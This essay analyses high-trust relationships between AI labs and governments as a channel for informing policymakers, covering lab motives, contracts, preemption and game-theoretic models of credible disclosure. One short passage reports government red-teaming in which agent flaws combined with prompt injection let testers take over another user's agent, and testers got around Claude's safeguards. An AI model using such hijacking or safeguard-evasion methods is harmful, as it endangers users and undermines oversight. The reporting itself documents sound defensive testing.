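# High-trust relationships between AI labs and governments as a way of informing policymakers about frontier AI

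## What is a high-trust relationship between an AI lab and a government?

A high-trust relationship between an AI lab and a government is a standing relationship in which the lab shares sensitive information early, officials rely on that information, and each side expects the other not to misuse what it learns. An AI lab here means a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies know things about their systems that governments do not, and a high-trust relationship is one proposed way of getting that knowledge to policymakers. Other proposals are to require reporting by law and to have governments measure the systems themselves.

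In *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* (January 2023), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, wrote that high-trust relationships between labs and governments, and well-informed policymakers more generally, seemed "robustly positive". He expected AI to keep advancing, "with fast-growing impacts on employment, the economy, and cybersecurity". He stressed that the views were his own and not his employer's. The essay is mostly about whether researchers can make advanced AI systems behave as people intend, and it covers these relationships in one sentence under "Policy and communications", the last of four kinds of work he listed for Anthropic.

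He gave no argument for this. The nearest thing to one is a later passage on how people respond to evidence, but its examples are newcomers who joined the field after some striking result, and labs that might agree to a pause if one of them saw something frightening. When a reader questioned the pause, Hatfield-Dodds replied that he had been thinking of other labs, not governments. So anyone who wants the case for trusting relationships with governments has to build it. It would run roughly like this:

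1. Labs have unpublished knowledge that bears on public decisions.
2. Officials lack that knowledge and cannot easily get it in other ways.
3. When a lab discloses it, officials' beliefs become more accurate.
4. Officials with more accurate beliefs make better policy, and make it sooner.

Each line depends on an assumption that evidence can test, and some of these assumptions are much safer than others. The word "robustly" also makes them harder to satisfy, since it presumably means that the relationship does good across a wide range of futures, whether AI turns out easy or hard to control and whoever is in office.

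### What labs know

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other lacks, as when the seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not. Governments face this with every industry they oversee, but the gap is wider with frontier AI. Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and the US military paid for the network that grew into the internet, so the state had its own experts on both. In a blog post on preparing for AI risks, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that the US government helped fund and develop earlier emerging technologies, whereas frontier AI is relatively opaque to it and private companies hold the critical information.

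Publicly funded scientists also cannot simply rebuild the models to see how they work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Those costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

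The gap is widest for these internal systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as a different kind of problem, because regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them. A legal power to demand information does not fully solve this, since officials must first know whom to ask.

All of this assumes that labs know what their models can do. They surely know more than anyone else about the abilities of their own unreleased models, but they don't know everything. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) warns that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Some questions also require knowledge from both labs and governments. For example, CSET notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological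 risks. Much of the expertise needed for those evaluations is secret.

Effects on jobs and the economy are harder for a lab to observe. A lab can see what people ask its own model to do, but it cannot see its customers' payrolls or what happened to workers whose tasks changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are now used in so many sectors that developers also find it difficult to track all the applications. Of the subjects Hatfield-Dodds named, the labs' private knowledge is probably strongest on cybersecurity and weakest on employment.

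### Other ways for officials to find out

Regulatory visibility is a government's ability to see what companies are developing, how people use it and what effects it has. Anderljung and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, argue that without it, regulators may target the wrong problems, choose remedies that fail or cause unintended harm. They describe several ways to get it. Companies can volunteer information. The law can compel disclosure, as US securities law has done for company finances since 1934. Auditors can check companies against an agreed standard, and whistleblowers can come forward under legal protection. A high-trust relationship is a form of voluntary disclosure, so its value depends partly on how well the alternatives work.

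Some disclosure is already compulsory. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for much more, including mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. It warns that without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew of it.

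A government can also measure AI without labs confiding in it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that states track AI much as they track inflation or traffic, by testing products on the market, following research papers and benchmark scores, and recording which industries adopt which AI systems. They shared Hatfield-Dodds's worry, predicting that if governments did nothing, the information gap would widen until new deployments surprised policymakers into "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". But their remedy was nearly the opposite of his. Although Clark worked at Anthropic, they wrote in a footnote that governments should seek no more corporate information than a standard customer could expect to get.

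For example, in October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, which it had developed with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing (renamed CAISSI by the time of publication). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best were right about 67% of the time, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. These findings did not depend on a lab's own account of its model. But outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company gives them access. The assumption that officials have no other way to learn about models is therefore false for many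 released models, though close to true for unreleased ones.

### What "trust" means here

Hatfield-Dodds's sentence joins two things that can come apart, since a lab can inform policymakers simply by publishing. A relationship adds something only where a lab would not publish, or should not. CSET gives the likely cases: companies may keep quiet about advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and about harmful incidents for the sake of their reputation, and a government may itself want some capabilities kept vague while it prepares a response. (CSET also sees strong reasons to make even fairly sensitive facts public, so the private zone should not grow by default.)

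The definition of trust that best fits this setting comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do a particular thing that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, people usually trust someone to do a specific thing, rather than trusting them without limit. An agency might trust a lab to describe a model's hacking skills accurately but give no weight to the lab's opinion of what the law should be.

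Both the government and the lab take risks in this relationship. An official who relies on a lab's account may make a bad decision and have to answer for it. A lab that reveals a weakness in an unreleased model risks a leak or stricter rules. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". He is predictable, but nobody brings him bad news. A government that penalized every candid disclosure would likewise soon hear very little from labs.

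Friendly relations between a lab's policy staff and a minister's office are weak evidence that either would tell the other an unwelcome fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objections to treating goodwill as the core of trustworthiness. We often trust strangers without presuming that they like us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

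Trust is also different from shared aims. Mayer and colleagues point out that parties whose motives already coincide can cooperate without trust, because neither is taking a risk. A lab and a ministry that both want more data centres can work together on building them without trusting each other. The relationship is tested when their interests diverge, such as when a lab finds a fault that would delay a launch. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued that a trustworthy party looks after your interests because it wants the relationship to continue. This account suits companies better than one based on goodwill. But critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that someone can keep a relationship going while ignoring those of your interests that you do not know are at stake. Similarly, a lab could answer every question an agency thinks to ask and disclose nothing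 else.

Trust also differs from verified knowledge. An official who can check a claim does not need to trust anyone about it, and past a certain point more monitoring means less trust. Most real arrangements combine trust with verification. In pre-deployment testing, a government body examines a model before release and sees the results for itself, but it still relies on the lab to have provided the right version and left out nothing important.

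Philosophers and management scholars developed the theory of trust mainly for individuals. It fits organisations loosely because the people who built up the trust change jobs, and a government is made up of many offices that may have different goals.

### From disclosure to policy

When a lab confides in officials, the officials' beliefs improve only if the information is true and not misleadingly selective, and if they can understand it and give it the right weight. Officials may not meet the last condition, since some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evidence on whether officials end up better informed would come from comparing what labs told governments with what later came to light.

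The step from accurate beliefs to better policy looks like the weakest of the four. According to the same report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Lawmakers who are well informed when they draft a rule may therefore be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it runs, which may make such thresholds less effective. These delays are a reason to want disclosure early, but also to expect less from it. The step also assumes that officials have the power to act and will use it for the public rather than for an industry they have grown close to (the problem of regulatory capture).

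Even when policy follows disclosure, it is hard to tell whether the disclosure caused it. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised voluntary tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced US models. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those disclosures may have hurried the work, but they cannot have started it, because President Trump had given his team its instructions in June.

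### Which part of the government

A lab deals with particular offices, and the ones that test models are not the ones that count jobs. These are the bodies that matter most:

- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the CAISI name in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which NIST, its parent agency, describes as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.
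- **AISI**, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which called itself the AI Safety Institute until 2025, studies and tests advanced models for the British state.
- **The National Security Agency** is the US signals intelligence service, and under Executive Order 14409 its director determines which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
- **The Office of the National Cyber Director**, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies.
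- **Legislatures**, among them Congress, the US state legislatures and the UK Parliament, write the laws that can turn voluntary disclosure into a duty.
- **Labour and statistics agencies**, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the UK's Office for National Statistics, collect the figures on jobs, pay and output against which anyone would have to check a lab's account of what AI is doing to work.

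## Why do AI labs seek close relationships with governments?

Labs have several reasons to seek close relationships with governments, and these usually lead to the same behaviour. A lab will ask to meet officials whether it wants to warn them that a model is dangerous or to sell them the model. The motives are easier to tell apart when they conflict, or when a lab has to choose which government office to focus on.

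### Preparing governments for dangerous capabilities

Informing policymakers about frontier AI is the reason labs state most openly, and the one Hatfield-Dodds had in mind. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, says that policymakers have limited visibility into recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI development). It asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and access to classified computers.

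Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published eight days later, goes further and proposes giving governments the legal power to block a dangerous deployment, backed by fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model discovered thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

A lab can state concern without giving anything up. Requesting rules that would bind the lab itself is better evidence that its concern is sincere, and Anthropic's proposed rules would bind Anthropic. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Still, a lab gives up little by proposing rules until a legislature enacts them. The best evidence would be a lab volunteering damaging facts about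 itself when it has nothing to sell and no law to oppose.

The Mythos announcement does not quite meet that standard, because it fits either motive. It got officials' attention, but it also advertised an exceptionally capable product. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such risks.

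### Expertise that only governments have

Labs also learn from governments. OpenAI's blueprint lists things governments have that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes what two labs gained from sharing their models with CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK up to 2025. Work with CAISI revealed two flaws in OpenAI's agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers could not use the flaws because other safeguards would stop them. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking an agent through the text it reads, and took over another user's agent about half the time. Government testers also found a way around Claude's protections so serious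 that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with the guardrails removed. A lab that wanted only good publicity could have offered much less. Neither institute can fine a lab or block a release, and the large contracts come from elsewhere, so the simplest explanation for this much access is that OpenAI wanted to find flaws.

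OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop some of its measurement methods together with the labs. In a critique that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the state's unique capabilities are a reason for the state to run the evaluations, not for companies to help design the evaluator. The government lacks access to models, up-to-date methods and the developers' talent, but Khan thinks it could acquire all of these. If so, joint design is only a quick way to fill the gap.

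### Contracts

The best-known government contracts are smaller than their headline values. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the award.

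The contracts became public after the news outlet The Intercept sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. The military now runs tools based on these prototypes on its classified networks. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, named eight suppliers for those networks in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, was not among them.

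Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. FedScoop reported that each cost between $0.47 and $1 per agency under deals with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government. Gemini still costs $0.47 until February 2027, but GSA now lists Claude at a 40% discount until January 2029 and ChatGPT at a 50% discount until December 2028.

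These sums are small compared with the labs' other income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so a $200 million ceiling is about 1% of one quarter's revenue. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the consultancy TBR, puts the same sum at 0.8% of OpenAI's rumoured annual rate of revenue in early 2026. TBR sees more value in the contracts that could follow the first, since a supplier that agencies already use is well placed to win the next one.

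An AI lab's next government contract could be much bigger than its last. The US government had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts by 2026, with a potential value of $91.8 billion, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. These totals cover every kind of AI contractor, so the labs' share is much smaller.

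Anthropic put its position on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons ahead of sales to its biggest potential customer. It lost the Pentagon's business and still wrote that no "intimidation or punishment" would change that position. OpenAI signed a classified deal, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons: the military needs strong models, and the company wanted to calm relations between the department and the labs. OpenAI also expected to join a departmental working group on emerging capabilities. A contract can therefore open a channel for information as well as bring in money, which makes the two motives hard for outsiders to tell apart.

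### Shaping the rules and avoiding harsher ones

Labs that operate across the United States would prefer one set of rules to fifty. Under OpenAI's proposal, which it calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common core of laws in California, New York and Illinois, give CAISI a formal role, and then preempt (override) state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over matters such as protecting children.

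Under OpenAI's wording, preemption would come after the federal framework is "in place". Khan worries that a statute can be in place years before it works. There are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and there is not yet a market of certified assessors. If Congress preempted state laws before the federal framework worked, there would be a period with no working rules.

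Anthropic is more guarded about preemption. It has supported several of the state laws, and Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that it asked Congress not to block them unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year preemption clause in a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption is so sweeping. A fair test of how much a lab wants federal oversight is whether it would accept it without preemption.

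Another aim is to avoid licensing, under which a company may not release a model until a regulator approves it. OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. OpenAI says that a new institution needs time to build capacity and that there should be no single gatekeeper. Those arguments are reasonable, but the proposal would also leave OpenAI with every release decision about its own models. Anthropic's proposal, which Khan likens to aircraft regulation, would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

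Officials sometimes offer cooperation as an alternative to law. When the White House announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If fear of legislation were the labs' main motive, they would presumably share less whenever the threat receded. In 2025 the US and British governments were playing down AI safety, yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving government testers access. State legislatures were still active that year, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

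Companies also try to influence the government's purchasing terms. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a proposed GSA contract clause partly because it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Anthropic and OpenAI also each spent more on lobbying in early 2026 than in any earlier quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

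### Standing with customers and investors

A government's good opinion can help a lab sell to other customers, even when the government itself buys nothing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Other companies are also worried. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, a design software company, built features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies, and told its investors that the dispute might hurt those sales.

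These warnings show that the motive exists, but not how much it affects what Anthropic tells officials. A lab that mainly wanted prestige would publicise its partnerships and keep disputes private, whereas Anthropic took its dispute to court. A more demanding test is whether a lab keeps sharing unwelcome findings when neither side can publicise them, but outsiders can seldom apply it.

### Advantage over rivals

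Some of what labs ask for would mainly burden other companies. OpenAI wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, and describes American leadership in computing power as "a frontier safety strategy". It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That would favour labs that already work with CAISI over foreign developers and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic wants a channel for companies to report distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model.

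All of these measures may be good for security, and a lab with purely public motives might ask for them too, but they would burden different companies. Export controls on chips fall chiefly on foreign competitors, whereas Anthropic would itself be subject to the blocking power it proposes. Compulsory evaluation lies in between. OpenAI says that it wants to avoid locking in today's industry structure, but Khan notes that audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The size of that burden depends on a threshold that the blueprint leaves undefined.

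Evidence suggests that rivalry alone does not explain why labs seek close relationships with governments. TBR judged that Anthropic's loss had made OpenAI the default substitute for defence buyers. Yet OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and says it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a "supply chain risk".

### What governments want in return

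Officials want early warning. CAISI has signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. For the same reason, the Pentagon's 2025 contracts required the labs to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise", according to an extract from Biddle's article in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four contracts also provide for the labs and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

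Governments also want the labs' tools. FedScoop reported that GSA's discounted AI deals serve about 3.5 million federal employees. In August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's own AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The military has asked for more than ordinary access. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it wanted a system with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI has said it will not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

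Both aims serve national advantage. When the Pentagon's AI chief announced the 2025 awards, he said AI was transforming its ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". An agency that needs a model for its own operations has a reason not to welcome news that the model is unsafe, which complicates the demand for early warning. Discussions about safety and contracts also happen at the same time. In August 2026, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while technology firms pitched ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

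### Do mixed motives make the information worthless?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She is right about the conflict, though assessors would still depend on the labs for access to unreleased models.

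An interested party can also tell the truth. OpenAI had something to gain from publicising its work with government testers, since it made the company look responsible. Its account nevertheless included the embarrassing detail that its engineers had dismissed two serious flaws. Motives are more useful as a guide to where a lab would gain by shading its account, and in which direction. The motives above suggest roughly this pattern:

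| Subject | Why a lab might overstate | Why a lab might understate |
|---|---|---|
| What its models can do | To win customers, investors and officials' attention | To stay below a threshold that brings new duties |
| How well its safeguards work | To release on time and reassure buyers | Little reason, except to argue for industry-wide rules |
| Incidents and harm | Little reason | To protect its reputation and avoid liability or stricter law |
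| Foreign rivals' progress | To argue for export controls or lighter rules at home | To reassure investors about its lead |
| Job losses | To show that its product can do costly work | To avoid a public backlash or limits on use |

A lab can therefore exaggerate a model's power and play down its dangers in the same briefing. An official who discounted everything the lab said would underestimate the dangers, because a lab's admission that its safeguards had failed deserves more weight than its praise for them. A lab that boasts to customers about a model's hacking skills may also describe them more modestly to the National Security Agency if a high score would make the model a covered frontier model.

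Labs also speak to several audiences, and officials can compare what they tell each one. In June 2026 Anthropic told policymakers that the dangers of advanced AI justified a power to block its products. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus four months later played those dangers down "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Nolan was instead struck that the filing gave about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can list a danger and still treat it briefly.

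A lab's interest is hardest to determine on employment. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint defines safety too narrowly to include labour displacement, fraud or discrimination, and that this is convenient for a company selling AI products. The omission is weak evidence that OpenAI is understating the risk to jobs, because a proposal about catastrophic risk would not normally cover labour policy. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic, which also sells AI products, has asked Congress and the states to overhaul unemployment insurance before AI disrupts work. That could be a candid warning, but a forecast of mass disruption also implies that Anthropic's products will be good enough to cause it.

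## When should a policymaker believe what a lab says?

An official who hears a lab forecast mass disruption of work cannot directly tell whether the lab is being candid or promoting itself. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s. In their results, a speaker's credibility depends mostly on how far the speaker's aims differ from the listener's and on what the listener can find out, now or later. It depends little on whether the speaker is an honest person.

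*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two groups. In one, speakers can say anything and the listener cannot check it. In the other, speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they report. Labs make both kinds of claim. An engineer can check a lab's report of a flaw in a particular browser, but officials mostly have to take the lab's word that none of its internal systems could carry out a certain attack.

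### Claims that officials cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed speaker can convey to a listener who wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication gets less informative as the two parties' aims diverge. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired an error in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

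*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), from an MIT course on game theory, gives the standard worked example. In it, the speaker wants the listener to believe that a value is higher than it is. The same mathematics applies, with the direction reversed, to a lab that wants policymakers to believe its risks are lower than they are.

Suppose the true risk of an AI system, r, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The lab knows r and the official does not. The official chooses how strict a rule to impose, a, and wants the strictness to match the risk. The lab wants a rule that is laxer by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants:

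- official's loss = (a − r)²
- lab's loss = (a − (r − b))²

The lab wants stricter rules for dangerous systems than for safe ones, and the rule it prefers is laxer than the official's only by its bias, b. But it cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the official took figures at face value, a lab with a bias of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.6 would report 0.55. The official would learn to add 0.05, the lab would then report 0.5, and the figures would soon become meaningless. Broad categories are more credible, because a lab that wants to understate its risk has to drop a whole category, which may bring a rule even laxer than it wants.

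The cutoffs between categories follow from one condition. A lab whose risk falls exactly on a cutoff c must be indifferent between the categories on either side. The official answers each category with a rule at its midpoint, so the lab's preferred rule, c − b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each category is narrower by 4b than the one below it. If the top category has width w, then N categories have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N categories are possible only if

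2N(N−1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so at most three categories are possible. They amount to "low", "medium" and "high", with cutoffs at 0.533 and 0.867. The table gives the most informative outcome for several biases. The variance is the official's average squared error after hearing the message, compared with 0.083 without any message.

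| Bias (b) | Messages that survive | Cutoffs | Remaining variance | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figures | None needed | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 and 0.867 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | None | 0.083 | 0% |

A modest conflict of interest does limited damage to a lab's credibility, but the lab loses that credibility well before its interests and the government's are completely opposed. A lab also lacks credibility when it wants the same decision whatever the facts. If the only question is whether to permit a release, and the lab always wants approval, the policymaker learns nothing from assurances that can't be verified.

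These are upper limits. Wolitzky points out that a "babbling" outcome also always exists, in which the official ignores the lab and the lab therefore has no reason to say anything useful. In the quadratic case, both sides would prefer in advance the outcome with the most informative messages, because the lab also suffers when the official guesses badly. A working relationship could help them settle on that outcome, but it could not add a fourth message at a bias of 0.05.

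### Why an admission tells officials more than a reassurance

Of the three categories in the example, "low" covers every risk from 0 to 0.533, while "high" covers only 0.867 to 1. The most precise message the lab can send is therefore "high", which is an admission against its interest.

The reason is that a lab with a downward bias doesn't want to exaggerate its risk. A lab with a true risk of 0.8 would like a rule of 0.75. Reporting "medium" brings a rule of 0.7, which is close, whereas "high" would bring one of 0.933. But a lab with a risk of 0.5 prefers to report "low" even though it belongs in the middle of the scale, so officials who hear "low" have to allow for such labs. If the bias is 0.2 instead of 0.05, a reassurance is even less informative, because officials can conclude only that the risk is below 0.9.

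The reverse holds for a lab that gains from alarm. With a bias of 0.05 in the other direction, the cutoffs move to 0.133 and 0.467. "High" now covers more than half the scale, and the most precise message is that a system is fairly safe. Some people see Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview as an example of this. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive described the presentation as "fear-based marketing". He runs a competitor, so officials should discount his remark too. If he was right, officials should have given little weight to Anthropic's general tone of alarm, but they had no reason to discount the individual software flaws, which engineers could examine.

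An official therefore has to know which way a lab is biased on a subject before deciding which of its statements count as admissions.

A lab that always wants the same outcome can sometimes still give useful comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two goods always wants a sale, so praise for either one alone would be uninformative. But the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a lab that always wants lighter regulation might truthfully tell officials that it is more worried about its system's hacking ability than about the system's knowledge of chemistry. This works only while the lab does not care which of the two areas officials regulate. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive small changes in what the speaker wants, and a lab with more customers in one field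 would have a reason to distort the ranking.

### Claims that a lab can prove

In theory, policymakers can learn much more from a lab when it can prove its claims. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie about it. If the seller says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

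Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result in what it called a persuasion game, with a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. Suppose that labs can prove their systems' risk scores and that officials at first treat silent labs as average, with a risk of 0.5. Every lab with a lower score will publish it. The labs still silent then have an average risk of 0.75, so those between 0.5 and 0.75 publish too, and this continues until every lab except the worst has a reason to publish. A lab could also report a set of possible scores that includes its true one, but if officials assume the highest risk in that set, the lab can do no better than report its exact score. On this account, a rule against lying and a firm habit of assuming the worst are enough, and officials don't need trust or a disclosure law.

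Officials can apply that habit only if they know what information the lab has. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Officials are seldom in that position with an AI lab. They may not know which tests it ran, or even that a category of system exists. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) notes that early drafts of the EU AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build many products. Regulators who had not thought of such systems could hardly treat a company's silence about them as a bad sign.

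Doubt about whether a test gave a clear answer has a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose half of all AI systems are dangerous and labs publish only reassuring results. A silent lab certainly has a dangerous system if every test gives a clear answer, but the probability falls to two thirds if half of the tests are inconclusive. Testing for dangerous abilities is immature enough that a lab can often plausibly say its results were unclear.

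Officials also have limited time. Milgrom showed that if a listener can take in only k of a larger number of facts, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker tells the truth but always reports the k most favourable facts. A listener who understands this assumes that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one reported. Officials will usually learn more by choosing the k questions themselves than by accepting a briefing the lab has prepared.

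Grossman considered warranties for products whose quality buyers cannot verify. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A lab could accept liability for specified harms, which would be stronger evidence of its confidence in its safeguards than a description of them. The comparison is imperfect because Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product. The harm an AI system does also depends on who uses it, and the worst losses could be larger than any company could pay.

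### Who else is listening

A lab with proof of a danger may still keep quiet because of its rivals. In Ding's model, publishing a verified hazard helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the lab is ahead, and the competitor may then speed up its own research. This does the most harm to a lab with a valuable lead, so the most advanced labs in the model withhold dangerous findings more often than the others.

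In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding issue a public warning, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a channel to defenders that the rival cannot observe, and assumes that a report through it does only two thirds as much as a public warning to prevent an accident. Even so, reporting rises to 31% of advanced labs and 33% of the others, and the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings. The overall reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so the size of these effects means little. The mechanism is still a good argument for giving labs a private place to report, which could be a government agency.

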